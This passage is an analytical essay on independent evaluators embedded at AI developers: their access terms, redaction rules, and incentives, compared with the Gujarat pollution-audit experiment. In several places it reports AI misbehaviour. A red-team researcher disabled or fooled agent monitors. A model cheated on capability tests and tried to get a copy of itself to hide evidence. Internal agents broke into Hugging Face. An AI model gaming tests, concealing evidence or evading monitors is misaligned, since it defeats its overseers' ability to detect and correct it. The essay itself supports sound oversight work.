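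Press accounts disagree about what METR may see at Anthropic. NDTV's story lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, lists these as material that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. If METR can read about a model's architecture but not describe it, it can still judge whether the design makes the model harder to monitor. If it can't read about the architecture, it could miss such a problem. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, says in the headline that the company will be unable to silence the evaluators. This is true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can still keep some of the evidence for them out of the reports.

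METR's agreement with OpenAI is much narrower. The first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. The parties have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. In a footnote quoted by the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The difference between the two companies' agreements more likely reflects what each was willing to allow than METR's skills or ambitions, since METR is the evaluator at both and the announcements came only a month apart. OpenAI does, however, call this arrangement a first phase.

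Goodfire will have a different role, helping to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishing some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could do a great deal for safety, but it isn't an audit of OpenAI.

The restriction on publishing findings about internal-only models could matter more than anything else in Transluce's terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model, but that everything Transluce publishes will concern released models. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deceptive behaviour in a model that only employees and internal agents use, it can tell OpenAI, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.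 The public will not see that result and has no other way to see how such models are used internally.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for these assessments that also include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure periods. A cooling-off period generally makes people wait before moving between an organisation and those who assess it, so an evaluator has less reason to go easy on a future employer. Responsible disclosure comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker time to repair it before they publish. The same delay makes sense when evaluators find a way around a model's safeguards, but less sense when they find that a manager skipped a promised test, because attackers can't exploit that. If the delay lasts several months, the model could also be out of use before the finding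 is published.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed rules on talking to staff. OpenAI draws up a list of approved employees. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Further rules govern what Apollo can publish from the conversations it does have. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. Apollo can publish this if it establishes the fact independently, for example by finding the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement from the company. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

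Attestation protects the company and readers against gossip and honest mistakes. An engineer may have misremembered the month, or not known that a second monitor was running. But when Apollo requests attestation, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard, and if the list of approved contacts is short, OpenAI might soon guess from whom. METR asked for private interviews, and it is hard to see how an interview can stay private when the company knows who was available and has to confirm what they said.

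Employees at OpenAI had a particular reason to be careful after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied that he had ever shared its intellectual property.

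OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it agreed with the letter on the need to keep advanced models monitorable and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

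Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. That belief rests largely on OpenAI's reputation, and no outsider has seen the evidence. A company may be unable to explain a legitimate dismissal in public, but it can also use confidentiality as cover.

Evaluators may be affected in much the same way whoever is right. The three said in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If OpenAI's account is accurate, even the employee it chose to work with METR either misunderstood or ignored the limits on what he could share, and others might reasonably worry about making the same mistake. If the researchers' account is accurate, the worry is much more serious. Anthropic's approach of telling staff to treat METR's team as colleagues at least removes some doubt about whether an ordinary conversation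 is allowed. Staff at both companies still cannot know how their employer will treat them after an evaluator publishes something damaging.

### Whether OpenAI met its pledge

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly compare it with Altman's own words. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four organisations really seem free to talk to employees. She pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she asks readers to imagine being an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. He has an obvious grievance, but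 he knows better than most what the investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed.

Mother Jones complains more broadly that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what it covers and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad defended the programme, saying it gives deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. According to the company's post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive resources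 such as source code, training data and monitoring systems "based on what each evaluation needs".

The critics are right on the narrow question of whether outside evaluators got the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and OpenAI replied by defending a programme of targeted assessments, which is not what Altman promised. Unlike employees, assessors whose access follows from an agreed question mostly can't stumble on problems that nobody thought to ask about. Finding such problems was a large part of the reason for letting outsiders in.

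Still, the agreements are a real improvement on what OpenAI allowed before. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, spent six days on site in total, whereas Apollo will have six people there for four months. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but also insist that it falls short of the pledge. He notes that the company tied the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between developers and the US government, but did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September.

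### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have also given METR access to unreleased models, on more restrictive terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The four participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information could be published, and METR then wrote the public report.

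Under that arrangement, a non-public fact stayed out of the report unless the company agreed to include it. METR now works under the opposite default at Anthropic, where a fact goes in unless the company removes it for a permitted reason. Both rules could produce the same report if the company withheld the same facts, but under the newer one the company has to remove a fact to keep it out, and METR can object publicly when it does.

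METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a product release. xAI did not participate, but it has since signed the White House Accord, as have Google and Meta, and so has agreed in principle to independent evaluation.

### The argument over redaction

Developers have good reasons to keep some things out of public reports, most obviously to prevent misuse. If an evaluator finds a phrasing that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing it would be reckless. Anthropic gives this as one reason for relying on evaluators, who can examine evidence that would be useful to malicious actors and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

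Protecting trade secrets is a second reason to allow redaction. Anthropic names information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. The concern is greater when one evaluator works inside two rival companies, as METR will. A company that expected its methods to appear in a report or reach a competitor would show evaluators as little as possible, so a right to redact can increase what evaluators see.

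Keeping trade secrets suits the companies, but there is also a safety argument for it. If a developer has found a way to train models much faster, a report explaining the method would help every other developer speed up too. Anyone who shares Amodei's view that the industry is moving too fast should not want that. But this argument applies to the method, not to the fact that a company's research has sped up or roughly by how much. Governments and the public could use that information, and it would help a rival far less than the method would.

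The main difficulty is that the evidence for a finding can also be confidential. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this was a key sticking point. Suppose a company rewards its models during training in a way that also teaches them to hide mistakes. An outside expert would need the details of the reward to check that finding, but those details are valuable intellectual property. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from removing something simply because it is unfavourable, but a passage describing them would be both unfavourable and confidential, so the rule would not protect it.

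Anthropic's August risk report shows how much information a public version can leave out. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, though a speed-up above two was plausible. METR, which read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

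The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it omitted the uncertainty. It is hard to see what secret including it would have given away, since the public version already mentioned the factor of two. The omission may have been careless drafting more than concealment. Outsiders learned about it only because someone independent had read both versions.

### Telling readers that something is missing

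As a compromise, most of the agreements let the company remove evidence but allow the evaluator to say that the company did so and that the removal affected the report. How much this helps depends on how often the company redacts harmless material.

Let *π* be the share of sensitive passages that would alarm readers, *d* the chance that the company redacts an alarming passage, and *h* the chance that it redacts a harmless one. When readers learn that a passage is missing, the probability that it was alarming is

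$$P(\text{alarming} \mid \text{redacted}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)h}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of sensitive passages are alarming and the company redacts 80% of those. If it also redacts 40% of the harmless ones because its contract covers all non-public information, a redacted passage has a 46% chance of being alarming, which is higher than 30% but still inconclusive. If narrow rules let it redact only 5% of the harmless ones, the chance rises to 87%, so a notice of redaction becomes a serious warning.

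The same thing decides whether notices deter a company from breaking its commitments. In the earlier example of the eight-week testing promise (a $10 million gain from a breach, a $60 million cost of exposure and a 0.9 chance of examination), redaction cut the chance of a published finding from 0.5 to 0.1. Now suppose that in the remaining 0.4 of cases the reviewer announces that a redaction affected the conclusions, and that this costs the developer *G* million dollars in lost trust. The expected cost of the breach is

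$$0.9 \times (0.1 \times 60 + 0.4 \times G)$$

and it exceeds $10 million if *G* is above about 13. So a notice can restore deterrence even if it does only a fifth of the damage of full exposure. But if an honest developer would attract such notices 30% of the time anyway, because confidential material is everywhere, breaking the promise adds only 0.1 to the chance of one. *G* would then have to be about 51, nearly as much as full exposure.

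Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information from METR's work, while OpenAI has a broader right to request the removal of "non-public information" from Transluce's report. A notice of redaction should therefore be more informative in METR's case. This assumes that Anthropic keeps to the categories and that METR complains publicly if it doesn't. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may prefer to settle the matter privately.

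Transluce will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is useful because readers will learn about evidence that Transluce never saw, which a notice about redactions in the final text would not cover. Sending the unredacted findings to the board committee lets directors act on a problem that executives would prefer to ignore, but it doesn't help readers who doubt the directors too.

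The evaluator can also judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the company's redaction decisions against four criteria, including scope. It also tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its own conclusions. Readers then don't have to guess from base rates whether a missing passage was harmless, because someone who has read it can say whether the company had good reason to remove it. This works only for material the evaluator has seen, and OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

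## What outside reviewers have found inside AI companies

In October 2026, six employees of the nonprofit METR received Anthropic laptops. METR had by then been reviewing the company's confidential risk reports for a year. Most of what outsiders have learned inside frontier developers comes from METR, and most of it concerns Anthropic, so the findings are a better guide to one fairly open company than to the industry.

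### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models the company was deploying in summer 2025. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic published the review together with the report.

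A similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 11 February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed it using non-public evidence and its own measurements of the model's abilities. METR received a revised version on 3 March, reviewed that too, and published both reviews. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, METR found the risk of sabotage low but worried that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the evidence of good behaviour, and that some misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed.

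METR was harsher in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and kept that verdict when it updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The conclusion could still be true, but Anthropic's policy relies on strong arguments in place of fixed tests, so a weak argument is a serious fault. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less conviction because models had saturated its best tests.

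SecureBio's pilot review covered the previous risk report, from February, and it shows how little a reviewer can do with a report whose author has missed something. In August Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapons classifiers had been off for about 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, and Anthropic had not noticed it when it wrote the February report. SecureBio could hardly have found it by reading the text. An auditor who sent test requests through every route into the models would have had a much better chance. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but this was the most concrete safeguard failure in either report, and no outside reviewer is known to have found it.

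### Tests of how companies monitor their own agents

METR had planned since 2025 to assess each developer as a whole, rather than individual models, and to combine the results into reports on the industry. The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was the first attempt. It covered the risk that the AI agents Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March might act against their developers' intentions.

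Around the same time, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR (2026). However, the researcher could plan in private. Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. That conclusion holds only as long as models plan in writing that the monitors can read.

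METR ran into a related difficulty at OpenAI in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version without some of its safeguards, along with the model's raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered none of its figures robust. It still judged, from other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement.

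OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared them. A later model that caused fewer incidents would be harder to judge, because it might have improved or learned to hide its behavior. METR wrote that a test before release cannot distinguish the two, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR also told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

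OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and on 26 August METR published a brief investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR lists this work as a partnership, so it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. But it examined what the agents did in a real attack, which pre-release tests may never reveal.

METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July, according to a notice accompanying Bot Mutiny's *METR: Anthropic AI Progress About 2x Faster, Evidence Redacted* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

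### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

If AI helps a company build better AI, which then helps even more, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards for them. In its longest investigation so far, METR therefore examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. METR published its answers on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

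METR's review ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, forecasts for a future model and about 15 interviews. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. Brinsa points out that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so outsiders still have only the company's own account of the split.

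The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

Anthropic's progress was an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include or how to build the scale, and other reasonable choices give rather different results.

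| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| The same data with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading, with one jump set aside | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The philosopher Ord, whose argument appears in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thinks the benchmark trend combines a lasting acceleration with a one-off jump. Anthropic trained its Claude Mythos model on a much larger scale than earlier ones, and a larger training run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. If 5 of the 19 points came from the jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times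 the old one.

The models that came after Mythos help show whether it was a single leap or the start of a real acceleration. After a single leap, later models should improve at the old pace from a higher starting point, whereas after an acceleration they should keep improving faster. The public could see few of these models, but METR had scores for three unreleased ones, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Those scores made a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that a single leap no longer explains the results once they are included. He is probably too definite, given how few models there are, but this is good evidence that outsiders should have access to unreleased models.

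METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

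METR was much less sure about the cause of the acceleration than about the acceleration itself. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR rightly gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may still fail.

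METR did not find a shortage of computing power, data or research ideas that seemed likely to halt progress within a year. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its latest view. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. METR measured only well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a checkable answer, so it is unclear whether progress on less clearly defined work has accelerated as much.

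### What readers have to take from METR on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic left in the headline conclusions but removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, the details of the bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models. METR wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

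Ord's objection concerns the benchmark trend, which is most of what outsiders can examine. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other reasons, and that the trend is only the main part Anthropic left unredacted. If he is right, critics can refute the published argument without addressing METR's main reasons, which METR can't show them.

Readers therefore have to judge METR as well as its evidence. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, but it did receive free use of the models. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, and reported that the team did not fully agree. These disclosures make METR's good faith easier to believe,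 but they don't show whether it weighed the hidden evidence well, which a second team with the same access could test.

The public learned a good deal from METR that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic had disclosed one unreleased model, Model 2, in August. METR revealed Models 3 and 4 and roughly when the company finished training them, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR also revealed the private estimate behind the August report's public claim, which was less certain than the claim. Readers can accept these facts without accepting METR's judgement about causes or bottlenecks.

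### The early-warning threshold

The private estimate mattered because it was very close to a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The threshold is meant to give early warning that AI is automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to reach it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says its newest model does not seem close to that.

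The other way is to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace at which models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at baseline. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because they might run twice as many experiments without improving models twice as fast.

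In August Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR examined this claim in a second document of 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is an early warning about how quickly more capable models will arrive, and a company can cross it while its current models are still unable to do great harm.

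METR and Anthropic could disagree about the threshold because the evidence was so close to it. From figures in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97, and the gap between that and the threshold of 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's later benchmark estimate, for example, was 1.9 with an upper limit of 2.8. If its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

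The choice of baseline matters even more. METR's figure of 1.9 is relative to the pace before October 2025, but Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress without AI. If that progress was 20% faster than the earlier average, the figure would fall to about 1.6. If AI was already helping in the earlier period, correcting for that would raise the figure. The right baseline depends on how Anthropic interprets its own rule, so an auditor cannot settle it by collecting more benchmark scores.

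According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's main complaint, that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. That complaint seems fair, given Anthropic's private doubts. In August 2026 Anthropic published only the more reassuring part of its judgement, whereas in a similar case in May 2025 it told the public that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards.

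### Anthropic's answer

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out Anthropic's policy, replied the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. In the same post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis and explain where it stood relative to its policy.

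The first answer came sooner, in a prospectus for investors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it warned in its draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the amendment also set the price range for the shares. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

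Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy allows the company to act on a forecast. That rule makes sense because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards.

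However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Based on her own reading of METR's report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's determination reached the same result, but the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some forecasts but could not publish them. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications", although its policy describes plans for this situation, including much closer recording and monitoring of its AI development.

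### Whether a review has changed a decision

Reviews have almost certainly changed what companies write. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 while METR was reviewing it, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. Reviews had a more practical result at OpenAI, which says it patched the serious weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring system. If the patches work, this is the clearest case of outsiders improving a company's safeguards.

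The evidence is weaker for decisions about whether to train or release a model. Anthropic called the threshold imminent three days before METR published and declared it met five days after, so the publication may not have prompted the declaration. METR might still have influenced the earlier statement. Its staff had been discussing the question with Anthropic's researchers since August, and Anthropic must have read the draft before 5 November to redact it.

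On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making later ones more capable, though safety research could continue. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. METR's published findings can't have prompted it either. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its first draft prospectus, on 26 October.

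The blog Tech Trenches also complains that the public can't tell whether the delay is real, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. That is true of the public, but the six METR employees at Anthropic could compare the planned and actual dates in the company's records and check whether staff used a new model for forbidden research during its first 14 days.

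## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The six METR employees work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and the company may choose not to invite them again. Auditors in most industries depend even more on the company they examine, because it also pays their fee. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, has pointed out the same conflict in AI, where evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

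### What an auditor gains by keeping quiet

Suppose an auditor finds a breach. Let *V* be the value of the business it would lose by reporting the breach, *s* the chance that someone later exposes its silence, and *L* what it would lose in that case, such as its licence and its other clients. An auditor that weighs only gains and costs reports the breach if

$$V < s \cdot L$$

As a hypothetical example, if the client brings in $1 million of profit a year and would otherwise stay for three more years, *V* is $3 million. If exposure would cost the auditor $10 million, it does better by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 30%. *V* can also be larger than the profit from one client, because other companies may prefer auditors known for leniency and move their business away from strict ones.

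In the earlier deterrence condition, *q* was the chance that an examiner finds and reports a breach. If an auditor finds every breach but reports none, *q* is zero, so even a thorough audit does not deter the developer.

Auditors can also be biased unconsciously. Psychological research by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein suggests that people cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, changing who pays the auditor might achieve little.

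### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict because an audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

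So *L* was high, but *s* was close to zero because the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the scheme, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

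Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
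- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

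Near the end of the study, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

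| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in 2010, and comparisons within the same firm also showed higher readings at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change. This is some evidence against the pessimistic view of bias, since the same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed.

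About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

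The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many of them still exceeded the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator warned plants of closure or cut off their power or water in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Truthful audits changed behaviour mainly at plants that had good reason to expect a severe penalty. A truthful report might have much less effect on an AI developer that faces no penalty.

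### Why the experiment cannot say which part worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still make them up. If plants can still choose their auditor, back-checks give only a weak incentive, because a reputation for leniency remains valuable. Changing who assigns the auditor makes little difference if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

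Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution under those rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, exactly when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after a recent back-check at one of their plants. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, and something else might have changed at the same time. The Gujarat results are therefore not a reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports from central payment alone.

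The package cost about $1,300 per plant, counting the audits, the checks and the pollution controls that plants bought. Duflo and colleagues put the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

AI audits would be harder to back-check than chimney readings. Two competent people who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, but two evaluators might disagree about whether a model can help build a weapon even if both are competent, careful and honest. Back-checks would work much better for factual claims, such as whether a company's logs of internal AI use are complete.

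### Ratings agencies, factory auditors and accounting firms

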